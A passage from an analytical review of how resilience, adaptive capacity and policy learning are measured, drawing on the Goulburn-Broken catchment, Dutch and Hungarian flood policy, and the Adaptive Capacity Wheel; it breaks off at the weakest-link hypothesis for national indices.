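Specified resilience is easier to assess, at least in principle. The team first asked what people valued in the region and which shocks threatened it. Then they looked for *slow variables*, which change gradually and control how the rest of the system behaves. For each one they tried to locate a *threshold*, a level beyond which the system behaves differently and may not return. They classed each threshold as known, strongly suspected or possible, then asked how crossing one could push the region across others.

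The last column of the table shows how *Resilience, transition and transformation* (2014), a draft reassessment by members of the same team, treats the thresholds.

| Slow variable | Threshold in 2009 | Confidence in 2009 | Reassessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree cover, middle catchment | About 80% keeps the water table down | Known | Model behind it was wrong |
| Depth of water table | About 2 m | Known | Kept |
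| Soil acidity | pH 5.0 | Known | Too simple; authority plans to replace it |
| Nutrients in water | Level that sets off algal blooms | Known | Right for a single lake or river, wrong for the region |
| Native vegetation for wildlife | About 30% cover | Strongly suspected | Separate thresholds for each part of the region |
| River flows | Not located | Strongly suspected | Still not located |
| Farm income relative to debt | Not located | Strongly suspected | Farms closer to the limit |
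| Irrigation works | Minimum reinvestment, amount unknown | Strongly suspected | Large public investment |
| Dairy and fruit processing | Minimum size, not located | Possible | Both industries smaller |
| Balance between farming and environmental values | Not located | Strongly suspected | Values fluctuate, with no clear trend |

Salt in the soil could start a chain of threshold crossings. A run of wet years lifts the water table to within two metres of the surface, and the affected farms produce less. Those with heavy debts go bankrupt, so the dairy factories receive less milk and may leave the region. According to the 2009 study, each job in dairy processing led to about four more elsewhere in the regional economy, so a closure would hurt many people besides farmers. A shift in values toward the environment, however, could make some of the other crossings less likely.

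Simply adding up ten scores would miss such a chain, but its economic and social part is mostly conjecture. The team could quantify only four thresholds, all biophysical, so nobody could calculate how many bankruptcies would drive out a factory.

### Did adaptation keep the wrong system going?

By 2009 the region had many of the features that score well on indices of adaptive capacity. It monitored its groundwater, had a regional plan and a body that connected farmers with scientists, and allowed farmers to trade water. But Walker and colleagues observed that all the learning in the catchment had been aimed at keeping the same system. After the crisis of the 1970s, people had asked how to keep irrigated dairy farming going, but not whether it suited the place.

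Each success in maintaining the irrigation system made it harder to ask whether the region should replace it. Pumps and drains protected the farms, the farms supplied the factories, and more people came to depend on both. The politically powerful irrigation industry also had good reason to defend this arrangement. An index that counted this activity as adaptability would have given the region a high score, even though the region was doing little to prepare for another way of life.

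The catchment needed a lot of luck to stay the same. The water table had to remain low, but there also had to be enough water for irrigation, and weather that helped with one made the other worse. If the dry climate of 1997 to 2006 continued, average surface water would fall by 41%. The processing companies had to stay, demand for their products had to remain strong, and the rivers needed enough water too. The catchment authority controlled almost none of this, since governments allocated the water and company boards decided where to put the factories.

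Still, adapting the old system is a mistake only if that system can't last, or if replacing it later will cost more than replacing it now. Otherwise the farmers were sensibly managing a problem in a productive industry.

### What happened after 2009

The Millennium Drought, which began in the late 1990s, ended with record floods in 2010 and 2011. Lake Eildon, the region's main reservoir, refilled in six months, although a 2010 forecast was for six years. The water table had fallen to well over two metres below the surface during the drought, and it also rose much faster than the researchers expected.

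Their model assumed a single aquifer, in which water flowed from the middle of the catchment to the irrigated land below. *Resilience, transition and transformation* explains that the irrigated land has its own shallow aquifer, which responds only to local rain, irrigation, leaks, drainage and pumping. Replanting trees farther up would therefore not have reduced the need to pump. A region that acted on the 80% threshold could have spent a great deal on planting trees in the wrong place.

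So the region was less resilient to rising groundwater than the team had thought. But the catchment authority and the public water agency were watching the bores and pumped in time. Their monitoring protected the farms even though the theory behind the assessment was wrong, which is good evidence for the value of adaptability. The case gives little support to the thresholds, because of the four that the team had graded as known, only the two-metre depth was unchanged after the reassessment.

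The economic record is less reassuring. The number of dairy farms fell by 55% in little more than a decade after 2000, and the number of milk processors fell from seven to three. The drought, which cut water supplies, and a strong Australian dollar, which made exports expensive, contributed more to this decline than salt did. Counting farms can exaggerate the decline, since the number of fruit growers fell by 28% while the area of their orchards grew by 26%.

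Governments meanwhile spent more than A$2 billion on irrigation works in northern Victoria, which includes the Goulburn-Broken. According to the reassessment, this investment postponed the transformation of irrigated farming. The Basin Plan of 2012 limited how much water people could take from rivers and aquifers across the Murray–Darling and set aside water for the environment. Governments recovered this water by paying for more efficient irrigation and by buying water rights from farmers. In 2023 the federal parliament made further purchases easier, so irrigators now face pressure from policy as well as from the weather.

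In October 2022 the Goulburn River flooded Shepparton, the region's largest city. The flood severely tested levees and building rules, but flooded houses are weak evidence about the region's salt problem. Better evidence would be how high the water table rose during the wet years around the flood, and how much it cost to lower it.

By 2014 the region had neither collapsed nor transformed. The 2009 assessment had predicted a breakdown followed by a shift or a transformation, but it gave no date, so a few years of survival can't refute it. Those years are also consistent with the view that adaptation was working. The cost of maintaining the current system could help decide between the two views. If governments have to spend more each decade to maintain the same milk production, the region is probably only delaying the change.

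### Measuring readiness to transform

Researchers have proposed many signs of transformability, and three seem measurable. One is readiness to experiment. The irrigated region experimented a lot, but mainly with ways to reduce dairy pollution and grow more with fewer resources. When planners and irrigators developed scenarios of the future together, none included transformation. An indicator should therefore count trials of other livelihoods separately from improvements to the existing one.

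Another indicator is the range of options people have, which depends on resources such as uncommitted land and money or workers with varied skills. According to the reassessment, Shepparton could develop new industries, an option that a heavily indebted dairy farm may not have.

The third is support from higher levels of government, which can change rules and pay for pilot projects. The purpose of the money matters more than the amount. Governments planned to invest A$10 billion in the Murray–Darling's water infrastructure, but much of it helped irrigators keep irrigating.

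Hardly anyone has tested such indicators. Walker and colleagues (2004) presented their list, which included trust and varied expertise, as speculation. The 2014 reassessment expanded the list to nine elements, drawn largely from other literature, and described how the catchment authority could strengthen them. In *Building resilient pathways to transformation when "no one is in charge"*, Abel, Wise and colleagues (2016) proposed criteria for deciding which actions to take first, such as how long an action takes to work and whether it keeps other options open, and offered them for others to apply and test. Testing the indicators properly would mean scoring many regions before a crisis and checking which later transformed. This could take decades, and regions that never needed to transform would provide little evidence.

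### Who decides what counts as a transformation?

The 2004 paper acknowledges that the line between changing a system and replacing it can be fuzzy. Abel and colleagues define it more precisely: a transformed system produces different outputs, and different variables and thresholds control it. By this criterion, replacing orchards with irrigated annual crops is a shift within the same system, because water still controls both, while replacing crops with a solar farm is a transformation. Researchers can apply the criterion before the change happens, which addresses the objection that "transformation" is a value judgement people make only afterwards, once they know whether they like the result.

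But the answer still depends on where they draw the boundary. A family that sells its cows and installs solar panels has transformed its farm, but the region may hardly have changed. The criterion also can't show whether the change is desirable. Goulburn Broken CMA, the catchment authority, estimates that the Goulburn River has about 10–20% as many native fish as it did before European settlement. People who care most about the fish may see little reason to preserve the present system, even though a dairy farmer may strongly want to keep it.

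Critics also say that resilience research ignores power and treats societies as basically cooperative. In response, Abel and colleagues propose negotiations in which irrigators, Indigenous people, environmentalists and others each develop their own plans and then work out the conflicts between them, with fairness as one of the criteria. This makes the disagreement visible, but participants would still arrive with unequal power, and somebody would have to bear the costs of change. The 2009 study more modestly suggested agreeing first on which futures nobody wants. For example, people who disagree about dairy farming may still agree that they don't want the land to become salty.

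The region's current strategy uses part of this research. Goulburn Broken CMA checks whether a proposed action avoids "new lock-ins" and preserves the capacity to adapt and transform. A record of which proposals failed this check, and what happened to them, would show whether the check has changed any decisions.

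## River flood policy: single-, double- and triple-loop learning

The Rhine flooded in 1993 and again in 1995. For centuries the Dutch had relied on engineering to keep water out, and a disastrous flood in 1953 had made them rely on it even more. This time the government also reconsidered that approach, and in 2000 it began drafting a programme called Room for the River (Pahl-Wostl, Becker and colleagues, 2013, *How Multilevel Societal Learning Processes Facilitate Transformative Change*). People in the Goulburn-Broken catchment, by contrast, learned a great deal about protecting irrigated farming but did not ask whether such farming suited the place.

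Giving a river room works because the height of a flood depends on the space it has. Suppose a river carries 8,000 cubic metres of water per second at a speed of 2 metres per second, so that it needs a cross-section of 4,000 square metres. Between dikes 500 metres apart, the water is 8 metres deep. If the dikes are 1,000 metres apart, it is only 4 metres deep. (The real gain is smaller, because floodplains are higher than the riverbed and their plants slow the water down.)

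### The three loops

Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, two scholars of organizations, described single- and double-loop learning in the 1970s. Fahrenbach and Kragulj (2019), in *The Ever-Changing Personality*, quote Argyris's later definitions. In single-loop learning, people notice and correct an error without changing the values and routines behind their behavior. In double-loop learning, they change those values and routines before correcting the error.

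Pahl-Wostl (2009), in *A conceptual framework for analysing adaptive capacity and multi-level learning processes*, used three loops to describe how the governance of natural resources changes. Applied to floods, they look like this:

- **Single-loop:** people improve what they already do. The river nearly spills over a dike, so they raise the dike.
- **Double-loop:** people revise an assumption, for example about cause and effect, but keep their basic values. They stop assuming that floods must be confined and give the river more room.
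- **Triple-loop:** people reconsider the values themselves and change the structure of decision-making. Residents gain a say in which land floods, and new rules weigh fairness and nature as well as safety.

The Dutch case fits this scheme only roughly. Room for the River could count as single-loop learning, because keeping towns dry was still a goal and moving a dike is also engineering. But it could also count as more than double-loop learning, because it reflected a change in values that had begun in the 1970s. In 1976, opponents of a plan to close off the Scheldt estuary won a revision that took the estuary's ecology into account, and after that flood policy was not only about safety.

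There is less evidence that the Dutch changed who decides. Rijkswaterstaat, the national water agency, kept its leading role, and the wider public had little part in making policy. In the 2000s, the government planned "calamity polders", rural areas that it would flood in an emergency to protect richer cities. It consulted the public too late, and opponents blocked the plan. Officials then tried to involve people earlier. This could be the start of triple-loop learning, but officials may only have learned that early consultation helps them get projects built, which would be single-loop learning.

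### Does the third loop exist?

Argyris and Schön never used the term "triple-loop learning" in their published work, as Tosey, Visser and Saunders (2012) established in *The origins and conceptualizations of ‘triple-loop’ learning*. They found that definitions of it varied, often had little basis in theory and lacked empirical support. They distinguished three meanings, which a flood agency could satisfy separately:

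- A deeper level of learning, in which an organization changes its purposes or principles. The agency decides that it is responsible for healthy rivers as well as dry towns.
- Learning how to learn. The agency starts commissioning an outside review after every flood.
- A profound change of identity, an idea that comes from the anthropologist Gregory Bateson. The agency's engineers stop seeing themselves as the people who defeat the water.

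An agency that commissions outside reviews may keep its old purpose and identity, so whether it counts as a triple-loop learner depends on the definition. Later works still define the term differently. *Triple-Loop Learning*, from the United Nations' training institute (UNITAR), defines it as learning how to learn, while Simon Fraser University's *Triple loop learning* emphasizes values and purpose. *A systemic approach to processes of power in learning organizations* (Flood and Romm, 2018) proposes a version that addresses power.

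The first meaning also overlaps with double-loop learning. Argyris's second loop includes a change of values but Pahl-Wostl's does not, so the decision to protect the Scheldt's ecology could count as double-loop learning under Argyris's definition and triple-loop learning under Pahl-Wostl's. According to Fahrenbach and Kragulj, both Tosey's team and Schön questioned whether a separate third level exists.

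Similar confusion affects the whole field. *Levels of learning* (Visser, Chiva and Tosey, 2018) lists 20 ways that researchers have divided learning into levels since 1963, and describes the field as having many concepts but few ways of measuring them. A researcher can avoid part of the problem by recording what changed (a method, an assumption, a goal or who makes the decisions) instead of only labelling the change single-, double- or triple-loop.

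### Who learned, and how to tell

Individuals, organizations and policymakers can learn at different times. An engineer who changes her mind about dikes has learned as an individual. Her agency has learned if it rewrites its design manual so that her successor works differently too. Policymakers have learned when they change laws, binding plans or budgets.

Surveys are best suited to measuring learning in individuals. A researcher could ask people before and after a workshop whether higher dikes always make a town safer. A comparison group that did not attend would help separate the workshop's effect from that of a flood in the news. But participants may give the answer they think the organizers want, and their answers do not show whether they will act differently.

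Researchers can track changes in organizations and policy by coding documents. They sort passages from old and new flood plans into categories, such as raising dikes, moving dikes or consulting residents, and compare how often each appears. Two people should code the same documents separately to check whether they agree. The method's weakness is that an agency can adopt new vocabulary without changing what it builds.

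Researchers can also start from a changed rule and work backward to the evidence behind it. In the Scheldt case, scientists had new knowledge about the effects of closing estuaries, opponents raised ecological objections, and the government changed the plan. To establish that the evidence mattered, a researcher would have to show that the protests alone would not have led to the same revised plan.

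Dutch experts learned years before policy changed. Before the 1995 flood, a group from inside and outside government, led by the conservation organization WWF, produced Plan Stork, which proposed managing floods on ecological principles. The plan became well known, so a survey of experts would probably have detected learning, but the government did not adopt an integrated policy that included ecology until after the flood. Policy can also change without learning. The European Union's Floods Directive, in force since 2007, promotes planning for whole river basins, and a ministry could comply with it even if none of its officials had changed their minds.

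### Comparing the Rhine and the Tisza

Pahl-Wostl and colleagues compared flood policy on the Dutch Rhine, the German Rhine and the Hungarian part of the Tisza. They divided each history into *action situations*, episodes in which people interact and produce something that influences later episodes. The revision of the Scheldt plan is one of them. For each episode, they recorded:

- the level at which it took place, such as local, regional or national
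- who took part and who led
- its phase, either in formal policy (from setting goals to monitoring) or in informal learning (rethinking the problem, winning support for a plan or trying it out)
- the knowledge, rules and practical results that influenced it and that it produced.

The team classified an episode as informal if formal regulations did not dominate it, most participants had no official mandate, and the results were not binding. The team got most of its information from interviews with experts and also used documents such as laws, government reports and newspaper articles.

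This scheme shows where learning took place but not how deep it was. For that, Pahl-Wostl, in *Multi-Level Learning Processes in (Water) Resource Governance Systems*, a presentation of the research, gives signs of each loop:

| | Single-loop | Double-loop | Triple-loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions | Nobody questions them | Many parties reinterpret them | They change, or new ones appear |
| Uncertainty | People use it to justify inaction or expect science to remove it | People accept it and acknowledge different perspectives | People put new ways of managing risk into practice |
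| Networks | People stay within their usual circles | People seek outside opinions and new roles emerge | New groups become established and power shifts |

The results were as follows:

| | Tisza, Hungary | Rhine, Netherlands | Rhine, Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal learning | A long series of connected episodes | Three isolated episodes | Three isolated episodes |
| Dominant level | National | National | State |
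| Change in practice | Weak | Increasing | Partial, poorly coordinated |
| Loops | Mainly double, signs of triple | Double, clear signs of triple | Mainly double, signs of triple |

The loops hardly distinguish the three cases. Hungary and Germany received the same grade even though Germany had put more of its new approach into practice. The comparison table in the published article describes the changes in words and leaves out the grades.

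Hungary had the most informal learning but the least change in practice. An informal network of officials, academics and environmental groups tried out floodplain restoration and traditional farming. A cyanide spill and further floods increased political pressure, and people from outside government led the drafting of a new national flood plan, which was unprecedented in such a centralized system. But the network's influence later weakened, and supporters of conventional engineering reinterpreted the plan. The network had relied on a few charismatic people and never gained a formal role. An indicator that counted workshops and pilot projects would have ranked the countries in nearly the reverse order of how much their practice changed.

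The centralized Netherlands went further than federal Germany, although the team had expected centralized systems to be worse at transforming themselves than polycentric ones. German states could have tested different approaches in parallel, but they exchanged little knowledge. In the Netherlands, experience from individual projects could reach national planners through Rijkswaterstaat's regional departments. The Dutch were also the most exposed to floods, so they had more reason to change.

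In all three cases the change took decades, and severe floods sped it up by drawing attention to ideas people had already developed. The year in which a researcher measures learning therefore affects the result, because a country that has just had a flood may look like a better learner than one that has happened to avoid one.

Three cases are too few to establish what causes policy to change. The team acknowledged that its framework leaves room for interpretation, which can bias the results, and that it had probably missed some informal expert networks in the Netherlands. The study also provides little evidence about criterion validity, because its outcome was the adoption of a new approach to floods, not a reduction in flood damage.

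A larger comparison has a similar limit. In *Adaptive water management and policy learning in a changing climate*, Huntjens, Pahl-Wostl and colleagues (2011) compared eight water management regimes in Europe, Africa and Asia and found that integrated cooperation combined with advanced information management was the key to higher levels of policy learning. Pahl-Wostl's presentation adds that higher levels went with more advanced strategies for floods and droughts. But an advanced strategy can still fail. In *Climate change adaptation in European river basins*, a related study of four regimes, Huntjens, Pahl-Wostl and Grin asked experts which protective measures were in place, planned or missing, and acknowledged that the answers could not show whether the existing measures worked.

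### Adaptive governance

In *adaptive governance*, institutions are set up to learn from monitoring and to change their rules as the system they govern changes. A flood authority, for example, could measure how much a widened floodplain lowers the water level and have a procedure for revising the plan if the effect is too small.

*Advancing adaptive governance of social-ecological systems through theoretical multiplicity* (Karpouzoglou, Dewulf and Clark, 2016) reviews 60 articles published from 2005 to 2014. They were selected from 385, mainly by dropping those that only touched on adaptive governance. Of these, 24 focused on adaptive capacity, 16 on collaboration, 12 on knowledge and learning, and 8 on matching governance to the right scale. Water was the most common topic, and most of the articles were about developed countries.

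The reviewers found little explicit attention to why governance fails repeatedly, and they doubted that the theory dealt adequately with unequal power. In one of the studies they discuss, Hurlbert and Diaz compared a river basin in western Canada with one in Chile, where the law treated water as a market commodity. They warned that adaptive capacity could become concentrated among a few large users, such as big farms, with easier access to water rights. A basin could then adapt well on average while its small farmers ran out of water.

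Other studies in the review attributed failures to unclear policy, a lack of political will and poor coordination between institutions. Karpouzoglou and colleagues also compared adaptive governance to a "magic concept", one with wide appeal and overlapping or conflicting definitions. This makes failure hard to identify, because supporters can say that an unsuccessful case was never adaptive governance.

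Sharma-Wallace, Velarde and Wreford (2018), in *Adaptive governance good practice*, identified methods that help in practice, including collaboration across levels, involving communities, building social capital, developing leaders, and using monitoring data in decisions. Their cases also included unsuccessful uses of these methods, so a checklist of the methods a government uses would not show whether it governs adaptively. The list closely resembles what earlier scholars had recommended. Those scholars may have been right, but researchers may also have looked mainly for the features they expected from the theory.

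### Are deeper loops better?

Tosey and colleagues warn against an uncritical preference for "higher levels" of learning. If a dike is crumbling before the winter floods, the town should repair it first and can debate whether to stay in that location after the winter.

Revising basic assumptions too often can also prevent any approach from working. Germany completed about 60% of its planned flood storage on the Rhine in nearly twenty years. At that pace, about 3% a year, the whole plan would take about 33 years. A government that changed its approach every ten years and abandoned the unfinished work would build about 30% of each plan. Farmers would also have little reason to move off a floodplain if they expected the next government to close it off from the river again.

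People can also learn while pursuing a bad or disputed aim. The calamity polders show double-loop learning, since the planners had accepted that they could not confine every flood. But the plan would have moved the damage from wealthy cities to rural areas. Its supporters could reply that flooding fields does less harm than flooding a city and that the government could compensate the farmers. Whether the plan is fair does not depend on how many assumptions the planners revised.

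Researchers may also be quicker to recognize learning when they approve of the result. Pahl-Wostl and colleagues judged all three countries by their progress toward integrated flood management, and described Hungary's return to conventional engineering as a "backlash". They may be right, since flood damage on the Tisza had been rising despite decades of engineering. But if the pilot projects had shown that restored floodplains stored too little water, returning to dikes would also have been learning. Researchers would need to measure how much the restored floodplains lowered the river, and how their cost compared with that of higher dikes, to decide between these interpretations.

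## Public institutions: scoring with the Adaptive Capacity Wheel

Much of what people can do about a changing climate depends on existing rules, such as nature laws, zoning plans and agreements between water authorities. In *The adaptive capacity wheel*, Gupta, Termeer and colleagues (2010) proposed a way to score such rules. They wanted to know whether an institution lets people adapt, and whether people can change the institution itself as fast as their environment changes. They define an *institution* as a system of rules, procedures and programmes that guides what people do. A planning law can be part of an institution, whereas the ministry that applies it is an organization.

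Institutions are slow to change for a good reason. The team's earlier working paper, *Institutions for Climate Change* (2008), explains that people would hardly bother to negotiate rules that might not last until the next day. After reviewing the literature and holding brainstorming sessions, the team settled on 22 criteria, grouped into six dimensions. They drew these as a wheel, with the criteria around the rim.

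| Dimension | Criterion | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | Problem frames | There is room for different views of the problem |
| | Actors, levels and sectors | Many kinds of people and agencies take part |
| | Diversity of solutions | Many policy options are available |
| | Redundancy | Measures overlap and have backups |
| Learning capacity | Trust | Rules encourage mutual respect and trust |
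| | Single-loop learning | People improve routines after experience |
| | Double-loop learning | People revise underlying assumptions |
| | Discussing doubts | People can be open about uncertainty |
| | Institutional memory | Someone monitors and evaluates policy |
| Room for autonomous change | Access to information | Individuals can get data and early warnings |
| | Acting according to plan | Individuals have plans to follow, especially in disasters |
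| | Capacity to improvise | Individuals can organize themselves and innovate |
| Leadership | Visionary | There is room for long-term visions and reformers |
| | Entrepreneurial | There is room for leaders who get things started |
| | Collaborative | There is room for leaders who bring people together |
| Resources | Authority | The rules have legitimate power behind them |
| | Human resources | Knowledge and staff are available |
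| | Financial resources | Money is available for measures and incentives |
| Fair governance | Legitimacy | The public supports the institution |
| | Equity | The rules are fair |
| | Responsiveness | The institution responds to society |
| | Accountability | Procedures exist for holding people to account |

None of the 22 criteria measures how fast an institution responds, although speed was part of the original question. An institution that revises its assumptions only every thirty years could get the top score for double-loop learning. Response time, which is very important for fish stocks, would be an obvious criterion to add.

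### Scoring a law

Researchers use documents, interviews or observation to score each criterion from −2 (the institution hinders adaptation) to +2 (it helps), then average the scores within each dimension. An average above 1 is positive, and one above 0 and up to 1 is slightly positive. For example, if the five learning criteria score 1, 2, −1, 0 and −1, the average is 0.2, which is slightly positive even though two criteria are negative.

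A real example shows how much an average can hide. Klostermann, Gupta and colleagues (2009), in *How to assess the adaptive capacity of legislation and policies*, published the scores for the Dutch law that protects nature areas. These are the ones for learning:

| Criterion | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | −1 | People must prove in advance that an activity does no damage |
| Single-loop learning | 2 | Authorities report regularly and can adjust their plans |
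| Double-loop learning | −2 | The goals are fixed and not open to discussion |
| Discussing doubts | 2 | People can take doubts as far as the Council of State |
| Institutional memory | 2 | Regular reports and monitoring preserve what people know |

The average is 0.6, so the law appears mildly good for learning even though no one is allowed to question its goals. Under such a law, officials could keep excellent records of a species leaving a reserve that has become too warm for it and still have to manage the reserve for that species.

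The overall result also depends on how the scores are combined. In 2009 the team added up all 22 scores and treated any total from −5 to 5 as neutral, so the nature law's total of −3 counted as neutral. The team later switched to averages, and the same scores then give −0.14, which is slightly negative.

### What the Dutch team found

The team collected 93 laws and policy documents and scored 23 of them. One researcher scored each document first, a second who knew the sector revised the scores, and a group of three discussed the final ones. An advisory group then checked the results for whole sectors, but not criterion by criterion. The totals could range from −44 to 44:

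| Field | Documents | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 7 | 12 | 28 | 20.6 |
| Climate and general policy | 4 | 13 | 23 | 19.3 |
| Agriculture | 4 | 7 | 25 | 16.5 |
| Spatial planning | 3 | 16 | 17 | 16.3 |
| Nature | 5 | −11 | 20 | −0.6 |

Nature would have scored even lower without the Convention on Biological Diversity, an international treaty that scored 20. The other four documents averaged −5.8. *Institutions for Adaptation* (Gupta, Termeer and colleagues, 2011) explains that Dutch nature policy tried to restore past conditions, such as those of 1850, inside fixed boundaries. Klostermann and colleagues add that conservation inherently conflicts with adaptation, so a low score does not necessarily mean that the institutions have failed. For example, a law meant to prevent improvising in a nature reserve loses points for forbidding it.

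Water policy benefited from centuries of experience and a reliable income, but part of its lead may come from the scoring rules. A feature earned 2 points if it already served adaptation, and only 1 if it could but did not yet. This favored documents that mentioned climate change, and water policy had taken up the subject earlier than most.

Documents reveal little about informal habits, so the team also carried out four case studies:

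- **Individual responsibility.** The team compared three places where owners were supposed to deal with rainwater on their own land. Many did not know about the rule, and municipalities sometimes solved the problem for them, which left residents unsure who was responsible. The rural case, Wijde Wormer, lacked money and entrepreneurial leadership. The urban municipalities had both but did worse on accountability and room for autonomous change.
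- **Water safety.** National flood protection had engaged many groups and was willing to experiment. But its success with engineering crowded out other approaches, and the state's protective role may have made residents passive.
- **Building in flood-prone areas.** Planners had visionary leaders and many ideas, but too little money. In Westergouwe, a housing project in a low-lying polder, they could discuss how to build but not whether to build somewhere else.
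- **The Wadden Sea.** This coastal ecosystem scored badly on nearly everything, especially leadership and money. Learning was the exception.

Like the Goulburn-Broken catchment, Westergouwe had little double-loop learning. The wheel has a criterion for it, but it is only one of 22.

### Adding motivation and belief

Officials may have money and legal powers but see no need to adapt, or doubt that they can. *Assessing institutional capacities to adapt to climate change* (Grothmann, Grecksch and colleagues, 2013) therefore added two dimensions to the wheel. *Adaptation motivation* is the desire to adapt, and *adaptation belief* is the conviction that adapting is possible and will work.

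They tested the extended wheel in the region around Bremen and Oldenburg in northwestern Germany, which has more than 2.3 million inhabitants. They analyzed documents and interviewed 23 people, mostly administrative officers and staff of expert organizations such as dike associations. The interviewees rated how relevant adaptation was in their organization, given everything else it had to deal with. They then chose the three measures they thought most necessary and effective, and rated how feasible each was.

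| Sector | Interviews | Motivation | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood and coastal protection | 5 | High | High |
| Civil protection | 3 | Medium | High |
| Water management | 5 | Medium | Low |
| Spatial and regional planning | 10 | Low | Medium |

Planners were probably unmotivated because they lacked the authority to carry out measures. In water management, belief scored lower than any other dimension, which could mean that officials underestimated what they could do. Civil protection showed the opposite pattern, perhaps because people whose job is to cope with emergencies are used to thinking they can. The region had also coped with every storm surge so far, so their confidence may be another case of the normalization bias that Mortreux and Barnett describe.

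However, the interviews may not have measured motivation and belief well. People in flood and civil protection said there was no urgent need to adapt because protection was already good, yet they rated the relevance of adaptation as high or medium. Grothmann and colleagues also suspect that some officials exaggerated their confidence to avoid blame or panic. They recommend using several questions for each dimension.

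Their way of combining the dimensions has a flaw as well. They rated the six original dimensions from 1 to 5 and the two new ones from 1 to 4, divided each rating by its maximum, and averaged the results. An average from 0.34 to 0.66 counted as medium. A sector with a "low" rating of 2 on all eight dimensions would therefore get:

(6 × 2/5 + 2 × 2/4) / 8 = 0.43

The sector gets a medium score even though it is low on everything. Giving some criteria more weight would not correct this, because every dimension contributes at least 0.4. Subtracting the minimum first, as in the usual normalization formula, would give 0.27, which is a low score.

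### Would other scorers agree?

According to the team's protocol, different researchers should reach consistent results when they score the same institution. Klostermann and colleagues expected judgements to differ somewhat, and found that they had chosen inconsistently, especially between 1 and 2 and between −1 and −2. These small differences can add up to a large change in the total, as in the National Agreement on Water, a pact between Dutch governments and water boards. It scored 23, with ten criteria at 1, seven at 2, one at −1 and the rest at 0. Scoring every 2 as a 1 would lower the total to 16, below the 18 points needed for the best category, and scoring every 1 as a 2 would raise it to 33.

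The Dutch and German teams each had other members review the scores and settled disagreements by discussion. This probably removed some mistakes, but neither team reports how often its raters agreed before the discussion. The recoding of the commons cases showed that such agreement can't be assumed.

The published reasons also show that the scorers strayed from the criteria. The nature law got 2 points for diversity of solutions partly because its goal is biodiversity, which has little to do with having many policy options. It also got −2 for redundancy, which happens to cancel out the 2 points, but the reason given was that nature is scarce and the law saves only what is left, not that the law lacks backup measures.

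One feature can also count several times. The nature law's regular reports are among the reasons given for the scores on single-loop learning, institutional memory, human resources and accountability. They earned points for the first three but were not enough for the fourth.

### Weights and conflicting criteria

Gupta and colleagues weighted the criteria equally because they had no evidence for other weights. But when researchers add up all 22 scores, learning gets 23% of the weight and leadership 14%, because learning has five criteria and leadership has three. Averaging the scores within each dimension first gives the dimensions equal weight, but then each leadership criterion counts more than each learning criterion.

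Grothmann and colleagues think equal weights can be very misleading, because some criteria may be "weakest links". If the only feasible measures are expensive and there is no money, good scores for everything else will not help much. One remedy is to average the mean and the minimum score, as Knieper and Pahl-Wostl did for river basins. For the nature law's learning scores this gives (0.6 − 2) / 2 = −0.7, which is well below the mean because of the −2 for fixed goals. But the formula would also penalize an institution for a weakness that hardly matters, so someone still has to decide which criteria are essential.

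Some criteria also work against each other. For example, strong leadership can reduce the variety of ideas. An institution that scores +2 on every leadership criterion and −2 on every variety criterion gets the same average across those two dimensions as one that scores 0 on all of them. The two would probably respond to a crisis very differently.

Dutch flood policy had a similar conflict. The government wanted citizens to take more responsibility for their own safety, but it also planned to make safety standards ten times stricter, which gave citizens less reason to do so. Gupta and colleagues reply that such paradoxes exist in society and the wheel reflects them. This is fair, but it means a perfect score may be impossible, and nobody knows which combination of scores to aim for. In a later article, *The adaptive capacity of institutions* (2016), Gupta, Bergsma and colleagues concluded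 that the main challenge was to combine decentralized participation with top-down leadership.

### Do high scores lead to adaptation?

Klostermann and colleagues said they had no proof that even a perfect score would lead to better adaptation. They considered that people might adapt most easily where institutions are absent, or that institutions might change only after people have adapted. They asked other researchers to find out whether laws with high scores lead to more adaptation.

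No study appears to have compared wheel scores with later adaptation. Of the 74 works listed as citing Grothmann and colleagues, none has a title that indicates such a test. Researchers have kept applying the wheel in new places. Heydari and colleagues used it in 2026 to assess climate governance in Iran. Saikia and Mahanta used it on the chars, or river islands, of Assam in India, and found institutions inadequate overall but better at some sites than at others.

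The Dutch scores are now old enough for a first test. Researchers could check which of the 23 laws and policies have been revised since 2009, how long each revision took and what measures followed. Comparisons within a sector would be the most informative, because the water and nature sectors differ in funding and in the dangers they face. Within water policy, for example, researchers could compare the National Water Plan, which scored 28, with the Water Test, which scored 12.

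Critics also doubt that a score can capture capacity. *Theorizing power and agency in state-initiated municipal climate change adaptation* (Fila, Fünfgeld and Lorenz, 2024) groups the wheel with composite indexes that treat capacity as a measurable quantity, independent of how people perceive it. This is a little unfair, since Gupta and colleagues say that nobody can apply the wheel objectively and that results always depend on expert judgement. But Fila and colleagues are right that power needs more attention, because the wheel records whether many groups take part but not whether one of them can overrule the rest.

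The wheel's creators defend it as a tool for diagnosis and discussion. In their view, a low score means a law should be examined more closely, and a coloured wheel should always come with an explanation. Used this way, the wheel can help officials discuss a problem even if the total scores mean little. The Dutch comparison showed, for instance, that water boards could raise taxes for their work, while planners and nature managers had no similar source of income and often depended on water projects to get their own plans built.

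But Gupta and colleagues also recommend the wheel for ranking institutions and for international benchmarking, and this defence does not cover those uses. A government that ranks low would want to know whether raising its score would make the country better at adapting.

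## National indices: what predicts disaster deaths, and what ND-GAIN and INFORM measure

Rankings of countries can affect where money goes. Adger, Brooks and colleagues (2004) warned in *New indicators of vulnerability and adaptive capacity* that national indicators would be an acceptable basis for dividing international adaptation funds only if the criteria were transparent and robust. Indicators are also easier to test on countries than on Dutch laws, because most countries publish statistics and many suffer a disaster in any decade.

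The IPCC's *Third Assessment Report* (2001) named six broad determinants of adaptive capacity: wealth, technology, information and skills, infrastructure, institutions, and equity. The economists Gary Yohe and Richard Tol (2002) drew up a list of eight:

1. the technologies available for adapting
2. resources and how evenly people share them
3. institutions, including who has the authority to decide
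4. human capital, such as education and personal security
5. social capital, including property rights
6. ways to spread risk, such as insurance
7. decision-makers' ability to manage information, and their credibility
8. the public's understanding of what causes the stress and how much it matters locally.

Yohe and Tol conceded that many of these variables can't be quantified, as Adger and Vincent point out in *Uncertainty in adaptive capacity* (2005). A national index therefore has to use stand-ins, such as literacy for people's ability to understand a warning.

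### Is a country only as strong as its weakest determinant?

Yohe and Tol also conjectured that the weakest of the eight determinants limits a country's capacity. If this is right, a rich country with excellent engineers and no credible officials gains little from hiring more engineers. The same two economists later tested the idea in Tol and Yohe (2006), *The Weakest Link Hypothesis for Adaptive Capacity*, with a formula that allows for any degree of compensation:

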